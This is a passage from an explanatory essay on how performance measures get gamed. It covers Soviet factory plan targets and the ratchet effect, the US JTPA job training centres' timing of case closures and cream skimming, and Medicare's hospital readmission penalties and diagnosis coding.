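Measuring output in physical units led to other distortions. A book on Soviet planning, cited on the question-and-answer site Skeptics Stack Exchange, describes a chemical equipment factory in Tambov that avoided switching to better models because they were lighter and its output was measured by weight. Another book quoted there describes a shoe factory that made 100,000 pairs of boys' shoes instead of men's shoes in a range of sizes, because it could get more pairs from its leather. There is weaker evidence for the famous story of a nail factory that made tiny nails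 when planners counted them and giant ones when planners weighed them. The earliest version the site's contributors found is a 1954 cartoon in the satirical magazine *Krokodil*. *Newsweek* told the story in 1957 about a factory on the Volga, but nobody in the discussion could confirm it.

### Targets for assortment, cost and labour

Planners used assortment targets, which specified physical quantities of particular goods, to stop factories from making only what suited them. The Congressional Research Service (1983) describes a five-year plan with a broad target for grain but none for wheat or rye, which left the detail to the annual plans. According to Kushnirsky, the list of centrally planned products had about 4,000 items in 1963–64, around 2,700 in 1968–70 after a reform shortened it, and almost 4,000 again in 1981. Even then, managers could choose the better-paying items on the list and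 neglect others.

In 1976–77, planners developed a way to tie the bonus to individual deliveries. A factory with planned sales of 100 million roubles might exceed some contracts by 10 million and fall short on others by 8 million. Its actual sales would be 102 million, but only 92 million would count under the new rule, because extra deliveries to one customer no longer made up for a shortfall to another. The rule cut bonus funds by 128 million roubles in 1979, but Kushnirsky says it had little effect on total deliveries. Plans, product mixes and prices changed so often that planners had trouble identifying real violations.

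Cost targets were meant to restrain spending on production, but they made it harder to improve goods. New products often cost more to make, so a factory could protect its cost figure by sticking to old ones. The 1965 reform dropped the compulsory cost target, and costs then rose quickly. Some Gosplan specialists wanted it back, but the government had proclaimed the 1971–75 plan a "period of quality" and did not want to discourage new products. Planners instead tightened the norms for materials, energy and equipment, and set looser norms for new technology. When quality failed to improve much, they added a target in 1976 for the share of output in the top quality category.

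Targets for labour productivity, or output per employee, were meant to stop factories from meeting output targets by using more workers. The 1965 reform removed these targets too and controlled only the total wage bill. Some enterprises responded by employing fewer people and paying them more. Party authorities opposed the layoffs, and planners also came to fear that higher wages would give workers more money than there were goods to buy. Other factories were increasing their sales by spending more on materials and wages, so in 1973 planners made productivity targets compulsory again.

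By then, the state had restricted both layoffs and pay rises, which left managers fewer honest ways to raise output per worker. They could still raise the figure without extra work by using expensive materials, because it was calculated from gross output. Kushnirsky says the restrictions made enterprises reluctant to accept high productivity targets.

### Sales and profit after 1965

The 1965 reform replaced gross output with sales revenue as a factory's main target. Sales revenue counted only goods that a purchaser had accepted, so a factory could no longer meet the target by accumulating unfinished goods. *Liberman Reforms*, a Soviet text, presents the change as giving purchasers economic control over production. The reform also introduced targets for total profit and for profitability, which for most enterprises now meant profit divided by capital. Part of the profit funded bonuses, to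 give factories a reason to use their resources well.

But purchasers had little control. Kushnirsky explains that they depended on powerful suppliers and accepted the suppliers' terms, because a broken delivery agreement could wreck a purchaser's own plan. Judging factories by sales revenue also kept the old bias towards costly materials. Factories concentrated on goods that used a lot of materials or finished parts from other enterprises, so they could exceed the plan in roubles while falling short in quantity.

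Rising prices helped them do this. According to Kushnirsky, the average price of machine tools rose by 42.5 per cent between 1975 and 1980, and that of trucks by 43.7 per cent. Plans were based on lower prices than factories charged, which made the sales targets easier to beat. Some of the increase may reflect better machines, but an undated CIA assessment found that official growth figures counted disguised inflation as real growth, because factories could set high prices for new products. The problem was especially severe in machinery, where products were complex and varied.

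In 1966, profits at enterprises under the new system were almost 25 per cent higher than the year before. *Problems of Raising Efficiency*, the Soviet assessment that reports this figure, cautions that judging the reform's full effect would require knowing how fast profits had been growing earlier and how prices and product mixes had changed.

### Two measures in the electricity industry

In the power industry, the sales target encouraged waste. Kushnirsky recounts that energy producers tried to sell as much as possible to other enterprises, especially near the end of a year when they might miss the plan. Soviet customers had much less reason to refuse electricity they didn't need than customers paying their own bills in a market. The government abolished the sales target for electricity and gas in 1974–75, after the world energy crisis.

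Another measure in the same industry, a target for reducing the fuel power stations burned per kilowatt-hour, seems to have worked. The Soviet writer S. Osadchenko reported the results in an article translated in the US government's *USSR Report Economic Affairs* (JPRS, 1980). Over the 1971–75 plan, fuel use fell by 26 grams per kilowatt-hour, which saved 21 million tons of standard fuel worth about 350 million roubles. Staff at participating power stations received 57.1 million roubles in extra bonuses, about 16 per cent of the saving.

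Osadchenko credits the whole saving to the new system, although newer power stations may account for some of it. Still, the fuel target had an advantage over machinery targets. Electricity is a uniform product, so a station couldn't improve its figure by switching to an easier one. But the target didn't measure whether anyone needed the power, so a station could do well by efficiently generating electricity that its customers then wasted. Fixing that problem required the government to remove the sales target.

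### Net output from 1979

The bias towards costly materials remained after the change from gross output to sales, and a 1979 resolution tried to remove it with normative net output. Planners assigned each product a standard amount of value added, excluding materials, and multiplied it by the quantity the factory made. They used fixed norms because enterprises had trouble calculating their actual net output, especially in dividing overheads among products. The two machines in the earlier example, with 40 and 80 roubles of metal, would now count equally.

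Kushnirsky gives the formula as

*N* = *W*(1 + *K*) + *π*,

where *W* is the pay of production workers, *K* is the ratio of other staff's salaries to that pay, and *π* is a standard profit on all costs except materials. Suppose *W* is 20 roubles, *K* is 0.3, the profit rate is 15 per cent and there are no other costs. The norm is then 26 + 3.90 = 29.90 roubles. A product that needs 40 roubles of production labour gets 59.80, twice as much, so the measure now favours labour-heavy goods.

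Net output was used mainly to calculate productivity per employee, which should cancel some of this advantage because labour-heavy goods need more workers. The resolution also limited the number of employees. Kushnirsky still expected factories to choose products simply because they required a lot of labour, and Osadchenko confirms that interest in such products had appeared. The Ministry of Heavy Machine Building, which tried the indicator early, found that it needed a further rule requiring any factory that departed from its assigned product list to make substitutes with the same share of labour.

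Osadchenko's figures for that ministry in 1978 are favourable but modest. Labour productivity rose by 5.5 per cent and the average wage by 2.5 per cent. Spending on materials per rouble of output, the problem that net output was meant to address, fell by only 0.2 per cent. He gives no comparison with similar factories that kept the old measure. The wider 1979 reform had little chance to show results, and Hewett calls the decree "virtually stillborn".

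### When targets conflict or cancel out

Factories could rarely do well on every target at once. Making better products could raise costs, and selling more electricity could waste fuel. Kushnirsky says it became obvious that when one indicator began to affect the bonus fund more, results on the others got worse, as multitask theory predicts.

Including more targets in the bonus formula didn't necessarily help, because success on one could make up for failure on another. Kushnirsky quotes a general formula by the economist Joseph Berliner for the bonus fund in an annual plan:

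*B* = *B*₀ + *W*₀[*k*₁(*V* − *V*₀) + *k*₂(*P* − *P*₀) + *k*₃(*L* − *L*₀)].

*B*₀ is the fund the five-year plan approved for that year, and *W*₀ is the wage bill from the year before that plan began. *V*, *P* and *L* are the annual targets for output growth, the profit rate and labour productivity growth, while *V*₀, *P*₀ and *L*₀ are the five-year plan's figures for the same year. If the coefficients *k*₁ and *k*₃ are equal, a factory that accepts two points more output growth and two points less productivity growth gets the same bonus fund.

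The 1979 resolution named productivity and quality as the main indicators, but Kushnirsky counts five that affected the bonus: net output, the number of employees, the share of high-quality goods, profit and deliveries. He argues that such combinations could do the opposite of what planners intended, because managers could offset failures on one indicator with successes on others. About 30 special bonus funds for particular achievements gave managers more ways to recover lost money.

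Sometimes one payment cancelled the effect of another. The 1965 reform charged enterprises for their capital so that they would use equipment and stocks carefully. But the state also took whatever profit was left after an enterprise had paid the charge and set aside its incentive funds. Suppose a factory earns 100 roubles, keeps 30 for its incentive funds, pays a capital charge of 7 and hands over the remaining 63. If the charge doubles to 14, the factory hands over 56 and still keeps 30. Osadchenko blames this offset for the charge's failure. Kushnirsky reports that the leftover profit was sometimes eight to ten times the charge, so profitable factories hardly noticed the charge.

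### The ratchet effect

Managers also had reason to avoid doing too well, because planners used a factory's results to judge what it could produce and raised its next target accordingly. Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole define the ratchet effect as the underproduction that results when firms try to avoid more demanding schemes in future.

Bain, Miller and colleagues, in *The ratchet, tautness, and managerial behavior in soviet-type economies*, model a manager who receives a fixed bonus for reaching the target and a further reward for exceeding it. In an invented example, a factory can make 110 units and has a target of 100. The manager earns a bonus of 50 per cent of salary for reaching the target and 2 per cent for each extra unit, and next year's target will be this year's output plus 3. Making 110 units earns 70 per cent this year, but the target then rises to 113 and the manager gets no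 bonus next year. Making 101 earns 52 per cent this year and at least 50 per cent next year. A manager who expects to change jobs after a year would do better to make all 110.

Managers are tempted to hold back on every measure that planners update from past results, and a longer list of targets gives them more such measures. For example, supervisors could not check the technical documents behind the norms for materials, so Gosplan started from the previous year's actual use and required a reduction. Factories responded by keeping their norms loose enough to reduce again.

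In the late 1960s, Gosplan began a study of how demanding enterprise targets should be. Kushnirsky, whose institute did most of the work, sees the study as an admission that incentives had failed to make enterprises set themselves high targets. One group inspected production capacity at representative factories, while another tried to devise a formula to measure how demanding a plan was. He judges the inspections more successful. They gave planners a measure of capacity that did not depend on what the manager had chosen to produce.

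Another reform tried to get managers to reveal their factories' capacity by making the bonus depend on the plan target as well as on how far the factory fulfilled it. Weitzman analyses this scheme in *The New Soviet Incentive Model*. As an invented example, suppose a manager earns 3 roubles for each unit promised, plus 2 for each unit above the promise, and loses 4 for each unit below it. A factory that can make 110 units earns 330 roubles by promising 110, but only 320 by promising either 100 or 120, so an honest promise earns the most that year. But if planners raise the next base target in response, the manager again has a reason to hide capacity. Stable targets would help, yet Osadchenko complains that plans and prices changed so often that the long-term norms lost much of their incentive value.

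### Missing prices and chronic shortage

Soviet growth slowed as planners were rebuilding the list of targets. In *Economic Growth and Slowdown*, Harrison (2002) calls Soviet production statistics a strong illustration of Goodhart's law and estimates that income per head grew by 3.5 per cent a year from 1964 to 1973 and by less than 1 per cent a year in the rest of the Brezhnev period. The timing alone does not show that the added targets caused the slowdown. Growth also slowed in the United States and western Europe after 1973, though less severely in western Europe, and planners had restored many of the targets because factories were already misusing the freedom they gained in 1965.

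The 1965 reform is a better test, because it reduced the number of compulsory targets. If the long list had been the main problem, factories should have served their customers better under a shorter one. Instead, they moved towards costly materials and higher prices, and customers still accepted what they were given. The test is imperfect, since the reform changed the measures as well as their number, but the result fits Hewett's explanation better. He argues that Soviet prices reflected production costs rather than demand, so planners could not trust enterprises to decide what to make and had to direct production themselves. Changing enterprises' incentives without changing prices and ministries' targets was therefore likely to fail.

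In a competitive market, profit can combine quality, materials and labour into one figure, because customers choose what to pay for and firms pay for what they use. But Soviet profit depended heavily on prices that officials had set. In the garment industry, the best enterprises were about four times as profitable as the worst, and sales growth depended more on the quality and price of the fabrics they received than on how well they operated. A profit target would partly have rewarded a factory for the fabric it received.

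The fuel savings in power stations are evidence against the claim that no indicator could have worked without market prices. Planners did not need one to know that burning less fuel for the same electricity was an improvement. Deciding how much extra steel a better machine was worth, or whether a factory should make more shoes or better ones, required some way to compare values. Adding targets for steel, quality and quantity did not solve this problem, because planners still had to decide how much weight to give each target. The longer list also did some harm, because it let managers trade one target against another and gave them more results to hold back. But most of the distortions it was meant to fix existed before the list grew, and they persisted when the 1965 reform shortened it.

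## American job training centres and successive changes of measure

There is better evidence on an American job training programme than on Soviet factories, because a large experiment measured the programme's effect on the people it trained. Congress created the programme through the Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 (JTPA). The programme offered poor adults and young people vocational courses, on-the-job training and help with finding work, so that they would earn more and depend less on welfare. The US Department of Labor was the principal, and the agents were more than 620 local training centres, which decided whom to enrol and how to train them.

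Each centre had a set of performance standards, and the state added money to the centre's budget if it met them. Courty and Marschke (2011), in *The JTPA Incentive System*, put the average award in the mid-1980s at 7 per cent of a centre's budget and the largest at 57 per cent. Centres could spend up to 30 per cent of an award on staff pay, but in one survey of 30 centres, only three administrators said they used award money for bonuses. Managers had other reasons to want the awards, which paid for more training and gave them and their local mayors a success to point to.

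### Rewarding employment instead of impact

The true objective was impact, meaning a trainee's earnings after enrolling minus what the same person would have earned without training. Suppose a woman earns $9,000 in the year after her course and would have earned $8,000 anyway. The impact for that year is $1,000, but the centre records only that she has a job.

To estimate the missing figure, researchers need a group of similar people who did not get the training. The National JTPA Study created one at 16 centres in the late 1980s by randomly choosing which accepted applicants could enrol and which the centres would turn away for 18 months. Courty and Marschke (2003), in *Making Government Accountable*, report that the study took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The Department could not repeat that every year for 620 centres, so it rewarded outcomes that centres could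 report quickly. The most important was the employment rate at termination, the share of a year's leavers who had a job on the day the centre officially closed their case.

The Department knew that this rate depended on local conditions, so it used a statistical model to adjust each centre's standard. For most standards, the national starting point was a level that three quarters of centres had recently exceeded. In an example from Courty and Marschke, the starting point for adult employment is 62.4 per cent. The model takes 1.4 points off for a centre where 35 per cent of trainees receive welfare, compared with 29.8 per cent nationally, and another half point if local unemployment is 0.8 points above average. The model didn't adjust for the kind of training, so a centre that ran long courses had to meet the same standard as one that taught people to write a CV.

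### Choosing when a trainee has finished

Job training has no natural end date, since a trainee may finish one course, look for work, and come back for another. Under the previous programme, which Congress created through the Comprehensive Employment and Training Act (CETA), centres decided when to close a case. Towards the end of that programme, the Department began measuring employment at closure, though it did not yet attach money to the results. Centres could avoid reporting a failure by leaving an unemployed trainee's case open. The Department found that some centres kept cases open for two or three years after their last contact with the trainee.

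JTPA therefore started by requiring centres to close the case of anyone who had received no training for 90 days. The rule stopped centres from hiding failures indefinitely, but they could still close a case on any day within the 90. According to Courty and Marschke, centres on average chose the day that gave the highest score. They closed a case immediately if the trainee had a job on the last day of training. If the trainee found work during the next 90 days, they closed it as soon as the job began, and otherwise they waited until the 90 days ran out.

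Suppose that 50 of a centre's 100 trainees have jobs on the last day of training, and each of the others has a 3 per cent chance of finding one in any week. Over the next 13 weeks, about 16 of them will find a job. If the centre closes each case on the day the job starts, it reports an employment rate of 66 per cent instead of 50, even if some of the jobs last only a week. Using real data, Courty and Marschke estimate that employment rates would have been about 20 per cent lower if centres had had to report on the day training ended.

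Waiting might also have benefited trainees by giving staff time to help them find work. Courty and Marschke looked for behaviour that this could not explain, and found it at the end of the financial year, when each centre's score was reset to zero. By then a centre usually had some idle, unemployed trainees whose cases it could close before or after the year ended.

Suppose a centre has a standard of 64 per cent and ten such trainees. If 130 of its 200 leavers so far have jobs, its rate is 65 per cent. Closing the ten cases now would reduce the rate to 62 per cent and lose the award, so the centre does better to wait. If 150 have jobs, it can close all ten cases, still pass with 71 per cent, and start the new year without them. A centre with only 100 in jobs has no chance of passing, so it also gains by closing them now. Courty and Marschke found that centres far above or far below their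 standard did close the cases of unemployed trainees sooner than centres close to it. Trainees' need for help is unlikely to explain this difference, since it has no obvious connection to how near a centre was to an award.

Courty and Marschke (2004), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, examined whether the way centres timed their reports took resources away from training as well as misleading the Department. They concluded that the practice harmed the programme's true goal. The centres that timed their reports most aggressively had the smallest earnings gains per trainee, which Courty and Marschke attribute to staff having less time for training when they watch the caseload for the best day to report. This is plausible, but badly run centres might both train people poorly and work harder on their figures, in which case forbidding the practice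 would improve earnings less than the comparison suggests.

### The end of the cost measure and the move to follow-up

Early JTPA centres also had a cost standard, which the Department had added to encourage efficiency. It divided a centre's spending by the number of trainees who had jobs when they left. Because a centre's budget was fixed, it could lower its cost per job only by getting more people into jobs, and often the quickest way was to help them search for work instead of teaching them a skill. The cost standard therefore strengthened an incentive already created by the employment rate. Investigations, including some by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, concluded that centres were favouring quick placements with no lasting effect on skills.

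The Department began to phase out the cost measure at the end of the 1980s and prohibited states from using it after 1992. Its stated reason was that cost standards had discouraged longer training. Courty and Marschke add that politics may have contributed, because the companies that sold classroom training to the centres had lobbied for the change.

Removing the cost measure had a drawback. The other measures were averages, so a centre could raise its score by enrolling only the most promising applicants, even if that left part of its budget unspent. Suppose a centre with $500,000 can either train 200 people and place 130, or train 100 strong applicants and place 80. The smaller group has a better employment rate, 80 per cent instead of 65. If the centre spends its whole budget either way, the larger group costs less per job, about $3,850 instead of $6,250. As Courty and Marschke point out,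 the cost measure had partly offset the incentive to serve few people. Mississippi dealt with the problem more directly in 1987 and 1988 by paying centres that spent at least 85 per cent of their budgets.

The Department also introduced follow-up measures in 1988, and by the early 1990s these had replaced the measures of employment at closure. One recorded whether a trainee had a job 13 weeks after the centre closed the case, and another counted the weeks worked in between. The count is harder to manipulate through timing. Someone who works only in weeks 1, 2, 12 and 13 counts as employed at week 13 but has worked only four of the 13 weeks.

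To find out how centres responded, Courty and Marschke telephoned staff at the 16 centres from the National JTPA Study in early 1994. Thirteen took part and 11 answered the questions about follow-up. Nine of those 11 said staff now kept track of trainees or their employers until the follow-up date. One centre called each trainee in weeks 2, 6, 10 and 13. Others paid for childcare, transport or clothing, and some pressed employers to keep a trainee until the third month ended.

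Some of this help was useful. A parent who can't find childcare may lose a good job, and the risk may well be highest in the first weeks. But the administrators reported that all contact and services stopped after week 13, which suggests the measurement date determined how long the help lasted. The administrators answered mostly from memory, and their answers don't show whether centres moved money into longer courses, as the Department had hoped.

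Courty and Marschke suggest checking employment on a random date within a long window, so that centres could not prepare for a particular day. As with random weights, a centre that cared only about its expected score would treat this much like an average, in this case the number of weeks worked over the whole window. The main advantages would then be that the data cost less to collect and staff have no deadline after which to stop helping.

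### Selecting easy clients

None of these revisions dealt with the choice of whom to train. A centre paid for high employment benefits from enrolling people who would have found work anyway. Opponents of performance standards had predicted this practice, called cream skimming, before JTPA began. The rules made it easy, because a person who arrived with a job and left with the same job counted as a success. In a sample of 6,500 adult trainees from the experiment, Courty and Marschke found that between a quarter and a third had a job when they started training, and many of those held the same job at the end.

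States responded by adding measures. In 1988, nine of the 16 states in the experiment paid centres for enrolling people from groups that usually struggled to find work, such as school dropouts or welfare recipients. This is the clearest case of an added measure doing what its designers intended. Courty, Kim and Marschke (2008) found that when the reward for serving a group rose, centres enrolled more people from it, and that the additional trainees were members of the group with lower expected performance. This result was not guaranteed, because a centre could have met its quota with only the strongest welfare recipients.

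In *The Performance of Performance Standards*, a book on the JTPA system and its successor, Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues (2011) conclude that cream skimming was an important feature of the programme. They also find that eligibility rules, lack of information and people's own choices explain some of the differences in who took part. An earlier paper with the same title, by Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, reports that the efficiency gains or losses from cream skimming were small.

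These findings are compatible because people with better job prospects don't necessarily benefit more from training. Suppose one applicant would earn $12,000 without training and another $6,000, and training would add $1,000 for either. A centre that always picks the better-off applicant produces the same total gain as one that picks at random, but it treats the poorer applicant unfairly, in a programme meant for people with serious barriers to employment. If training would add $2,000 for the poorer applicant, picking the better-off one is also wasteful. The small efficiency effect suggests that the strongest applicants gained neither much more nor much less than others, so the enrolment measures were probably more valuable for fairness than for total earnings.

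Heckman and colleagues also found that the short-term measures were only weakly, and sometimes negatively, related to long-term impact, which means they had poor congruity. One reason is that a good programme may lead people into further schooling, which may lower their employment and earnings at first and raise them later (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2011). A trainee who enrols at a community college after her course counts as a failure at week 13, even if the centre reports her outcome honestly.

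### A before-and-after test for distortion

A measure may be a poor guide from the start, or it may become one because the principal rewards it. Courty and Marschke (2004), in *A General Test of Gaming*, proposed a way to detect the second problem without catching anyone in the act. Let *M* be a centre's score on the measure and *V* its contribution to the true objective, here the earnings impact of its training. The test compares how closely the two move together across centres before and after the measure starts to count:

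*Δ* = corr(*M*, *V*) when rewarded − corr(*M*, *V*) when not rewarded.

A negative *Δ* is taken as a sign of gaming. An invented example shows why. Before the reward, a centre's score is the quality of its training plus luck, and its impact is the quality alone. Quality and luck are independent and equally variable, so the correlation between score and impact is 0.71. Once the score earns money, centres also game it. The amount of gaming varies from centre to centre as much as quality does and is unrelated to it. Each unit of gaming raises the score by 1 and, by using up staff time, lowers the impact by 0.5. The correlation falls to 0.26. If gaming did enough damage, the centres with the highest scores could have the lowest impact.

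Courty and Marschke could apply the idea to the follow-up measures because the Department started rewarding performance on them partway through the programme's life. The published version, *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008), found weak evidence of distortion in the training data.

A small fall in the correlation is only weak evidence that centres aren't gaming. If every centre in the example gamed by the same amount, all the scores would rise together and the correlation would stay at 0.71, even though training had got worse everywhere. The correlation also can't fall much if the measure was barely related to impact to begin with, as Heckman and colleagues found for JTPA's short-term measures. And the correlation can fall without any gaming. If the reward led the worst centres to improve, so that the variance in quality fell to a quarter of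 its earlier level, luck would explain more of the remaining differences in scores and the correlation would fall to 0.45. A principal who uses the test should therefore also check whether average impact has risen or fallen.

Courty and Marschke argue that the only way to identify a good measure is to try it out, because a high correlation with the principal's goal can disappear once the principal rewards the measure. That goes too far for some of the gaming in this case, which the Department could have foreseen. It had already seen centres delay their reports under CETA, and critics had predicted cream skimming. But it probably could not have foreseen that centres would ring employers to ask them to keep someone for another few weeks.

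### Whether the revisions helped

The revisions probably improved matters, but the evidence is much stronger for better reporting than for better training. The 90-day rule ended the practice of leaving failures unreported for years, and measuring employment over several weeks reduced the gain from choosing a favourable date. Payments for enrolling disadvantaged groups changed who got in. However, Courty and Marschke base their view that the changes were improvements on the design of the measures and on what managers said, without comparing trainees' earnings gains before and after. They also acknowledge that political pressure could explain some of the revisions, though they found no evidence of it in the main changes they studied, apart from the lobbying over the cost measure. The Department also took most of a decade to replace a measure whose weakness it had partly seen under CETA.

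The Workforce Investment Act of 1998 (WIA), which replaced JTPA in 2000, extended follow-up from three months to six. It also added satisfaction surveys of trainees and employers, and a measure of how much each trainee's earnings had changed since before the programme. The earnings measure was meant to make cream skimming less attractive, because a centre would get little credit for someone who was already earning well.

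But people often enrol just after their earnings have dropped. Suppose a man who normally earns $10,000 a year loses his job, earns $4,000, enrols, and then returns to his usual income. The measure records a gain of $6,000 even if the course taught him nothing. Economists call this temporary drop the Ashenfelter dip. Centres therefore have a new reason to favour applicants who have had a bad year and are likely to recover.

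Later evidence shows that the old behaviour continued under WIA. Heckman and colleagues cite a 2002 GAO report, which found that the need to meet performance levels "may be the driving factor" in deciding who received services locally. They also note that states and centres had reason to hold back at first because officials wanted to show continuous improvement, an incentive much like the Soviet ratchet effect. The pressure for improvement probably also encouraged them to choose trainees with better prospects and to limit intensive training, two of the problems that earlier revisions had tried to fix.

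## Hospital readmission penalties and the measures added around them

Medicare, the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over, pays a hospital a single price for each stay. A hospital can save money by sending patients home early, and if they come back, it can bill for a second stay. In 2010 Congress tried to change this by creating the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program, which cuts payments to hospitals whose patients return too often. The principal is the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, and the agents are more than 3,000 general hospitals. According to CMS's *Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program*, the aim is for hospitals to communicate better with patients and coordinate their care, so that fewer need to return. The proxy is the share of patients who return to hospital within 30 days of leaving.

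### How the penalty works

The penalties began in October 2012 and first covered heart attack, heart failure and pneumonia. CMS later added chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), coronary bypass surgery, and planned hip and knee replacements. Except for some planned readmissions, a readmission counts whatever the reason for it and whichever hospital admits the patient, so a hospital gains nothing by sending returning patients elsewhere.

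To calculate a hospital's excess readmission ratio for each condition, CMS divides the readmission rate predicted from the hospital's own record by the rate expected if an average hospital had treated the same patients. *Mandated report* (2018), from MedPAC, the commission that advises Congress on Medicare, explains that the predicted rate blends the hospital's results with the national average. The national average gets more weight for small hospitals, whose bad results may be mostly chance.

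The penalty, as a share of the hospital's Medicare payments, is

penalty = Σ *s*ᵢ × max(*R*ᵢ − *m*ᵢ, 0), up to a limit of 3 per cent,

where *s*ᵢ is the share of those payments that comes from condition *i*, *R*ᵢ is the hospital's ratio for that condition, and *m*ᵢ is the median ratio among similar hospitals. CMS also applies a modifier to keep total penalties in line with an earlier version of the formula, which the following example leaves out.

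Suppose a hospital receives $100 million a year from Medicare, including $6 million for 600 heart failure patients at $10,000 each. CMS expects 20 per cent of them to return, but the hospital's figure is 22 per cent, so its ratio is 1.10. If the median ratio is 1.00 and the hospital does no worse than the median on everything else, the penalty is 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.6 per cent. CMS applies it to payments for all conditions, so the hospital loses $600,000.

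The hospital had 12 more readmissions than expected (132 instead of 120), so each excess readmission cost it $50,000, five times the price of a stay. The multiple is one divided by the expected rate, so an excess readmission costs more when the expected rate is lower. At an expected rate of 16 per cent, it would cost $62,500. MedPAC has long argued that the incentive is too large. However, most hospitals lose only a small share of their total income. *CMS*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that 70.1 per cent of hospitals face penalties below 1 per cent in fiscal year 2026.

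### Risk adjustment and the recording of diagnoses

If CMS compared raw readmission rates, a hospital could improve its figure by avoiding frail patients, much as job training centres did by enrolling people who already had jobs. Risk adjustment is the added measure meant to prevent this. CMS raises the expected rate for hospitals with older and sicker patients, but it judges how sick they are by the diagnoses that hospitals and doctors list on their bills.

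*Incorporating Present-on-Admission Indicators in Medicare Claims* describes how CMS's risk adjustment uses diagnoses from the stay and from the previous 12 months. CMS leaves out diagnoses from the stay that could be complications of care, so that a hospital that gives a patient an infection doesn't get credit for treating a sicker patient.

Recording more diagnoses can still lower the adjusted rate. If the hospital in the example records more diagnoses for its heart failure patients and the expected rate rises from 20 to 22 per cent, its ratio falls to 1.00 and the penalty disappears, although just as many patients return. This works only if the hospital adds more diagnoses than others do, because the ratio measures relative performance. If every hospital records more diagnoses and CMS updates its model, hospitals gain nothing on average. But a researcher who applies one fixed model to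 several years of data will see adjusted readmissions fall everywhere.

Andrew Ibrahim and colleagues at the University of Michigan found in 2018 that much of the programme's apparent success came from coding. They studied 6.3 million admissions from 2008 to 2014 at 3,259 hospitals subject to the programme and 1,115 control hospitals. According to the University of Michigan's *Hospital readmission reduction*, the number of secondary diagnoses rose by 39 per cent at hospitals in the programme and 20 per cent at the control hospitals, and coding could account for 63 per cent of the fall in readmissions. The increase looks like gaming, but the researchers said they couldn't tell whether hospitals were exaggerating, had previously recorded too few diagnoses, or really had sicker patients.

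Ody, Msall and colleagues, in *Decreases In Readmissions Credited To Medicare’s Program To Reduce Hospital Readmissions*, attribute much of the rise in recorded diagnoses to a change in the electronic claim form. Before 2011, the form had room for only nine or ten diagnoses, and CMS then introduced a version with room for 25. In November 2010, 81 per cent of admissions listed nine or ten diagnoses. In January 2011, only 15 per cent did, and 70 per cent listed eleven or more. The share with eight or fewer barely changed, which is hard to explain if hospitals had suddenly started padding their records.

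Ody and colleagues then calculated adjusted readmission rates twice, once with all the diagnoses and once with only the first nine on each claim. Between the programme's creation and the first penalties, rates fell faster than the earlier trend by 1.04 percentage points a year with all the diagnoses and by 0.54 with only nine, which is 48 per cent less. The wider form can also explain why diagnoses rose more at hospitals subject to the programme, since their patients had more conditions to report and the old limit had left more of them out.

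In *Association Between Medicare Policy Reforms and Changes in Hospitalized Medicare Beneficiaries' Severity* (2019), Sukul, Hoffman and colleagues checked this using 48 million discharges. They looked for a jump on 1 January 2011 in the number of condition categories, the groups of related diagnoses that risk adjustment uses. The number rose by 17.7 per cent for the three conditions with penalties and 17.9 per cent for all others. If hospitals had used the extra space mainly to avoid penalties, the first figure should have been clearly higher.

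Some evidence suggests that hospitals later responded in a more targeted way. After hospitals qualified for separate payments for using electronic health records, the number of conditions recorded per patient rose by 0.195 among patients with penalised conditions and fell by 0.016 among other patients. Hospitals may have used their new software where it affected penalties, but they have other reasons to document more. *Trends in Diagnosis Related Groups for Inpatient Admissions* links a shift towards higher-severity billing between 2012 and 2016 to at least $1.2 billion in extra payments. The shift was most notable for heart failure, COPD and pneumonia, which all carry readmission penalties, but hospitals would have gained from higher-severity billing even without the penalties.

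Raw readmission rates avoid the coding problem, which probably makes the adjusted figures overstate the improvement. MedPAC found that raw rates across all conditions fell from 16.7 per cent in 2010 to 15.6 per cent in 2016, after correcting an error that had put the 2016 figure at 15.0. It argues that this fall understates the improvement, because hospitals were increasingly treating milder cases without admitting them. Heart failure admissions per person fell by 9.1 per cent between 2010 and 2017, and the patients still admitted were less likely to go straight home without further care.

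Neither figure establishes that the penalties caused the improvement. Early studies had credited the programme because readmissions fell most at the hospitals and for the conditions it covered. But these began with higher rates, around 20.5 per cent, so the same proportional fall would take more percentage points off them. A fall of one tenth takes 2 points off a rate of 20 per cent and 1.5 points off a rate of 15. When Ody and colleagues compared proportional falls, they found no significant difference between the penalised conditions and either of their control groups. They conclude that the programme either had no effect or reduced readmissions throughout the hospital system by about half as much as earlier studies had suggested. The second is quite possible, since a hospital that improves its discharge planning for heart failure may well use it for all its patients.

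The extra diagnoses made the adjustment only slightly more accurate. In pairs of patients with the penalised conditions where only one returned, Sukul and colleagues' model gave that patient the higher risk about 60 per cent of the time before 2011 and 61 per cent afterwards. Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The adjustment therefore misses most of what makes patients return, and a hospital that could spot frail patients would still gain by avoiding them. None of these studies tested whether hospitals did so.

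Poverty was one of the missing factors. Hospitals with many poor patients received more than their share of the early penalties, so CMS changed the formula again. Yang, Huckfeldt and colleagues explain in *Did the Hospital Readmissions Reduction Program Reduce Readmissions without Hurting Patient Outcomes* that CMS now sorts hospitals into five groups by how many of their patients also qualify for Medicaid, the insurance programme for people with low incomes, and compares each hospital only with others in its group. Becker's Hospital Review reports that the average penalty in fiscal 2026 is 0.33 per cent for the hospitals with the most such patients and 0.35 per cent for those with the fewest. The change has evened out the penalties, as CMS wanted, although comparing hospitals only within their groups almost guarantees that result. But if hospitals in poor areas do give worse care, they now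 avoid part of the penalty for it.

### Patients who return without being readmitted

A patient who returns to hospital and stays overnight may not count as readmitted, because doctors often keep people under observation while they decide whether to admit them, and Medicare classes this as outpatient care. Emergency department visits that end with the patient going home don't count either. RACmonitor's *Understanding the Hospital Readmission Reduction Program*, a trade commentary, lists greater use of observation among the ways hospitals can affect their results. Observation can also leave patients without nursing home coverage, because Medicare traditionally pays for a nursing home only after three days as an inpatient, and time under observation doesn't count.

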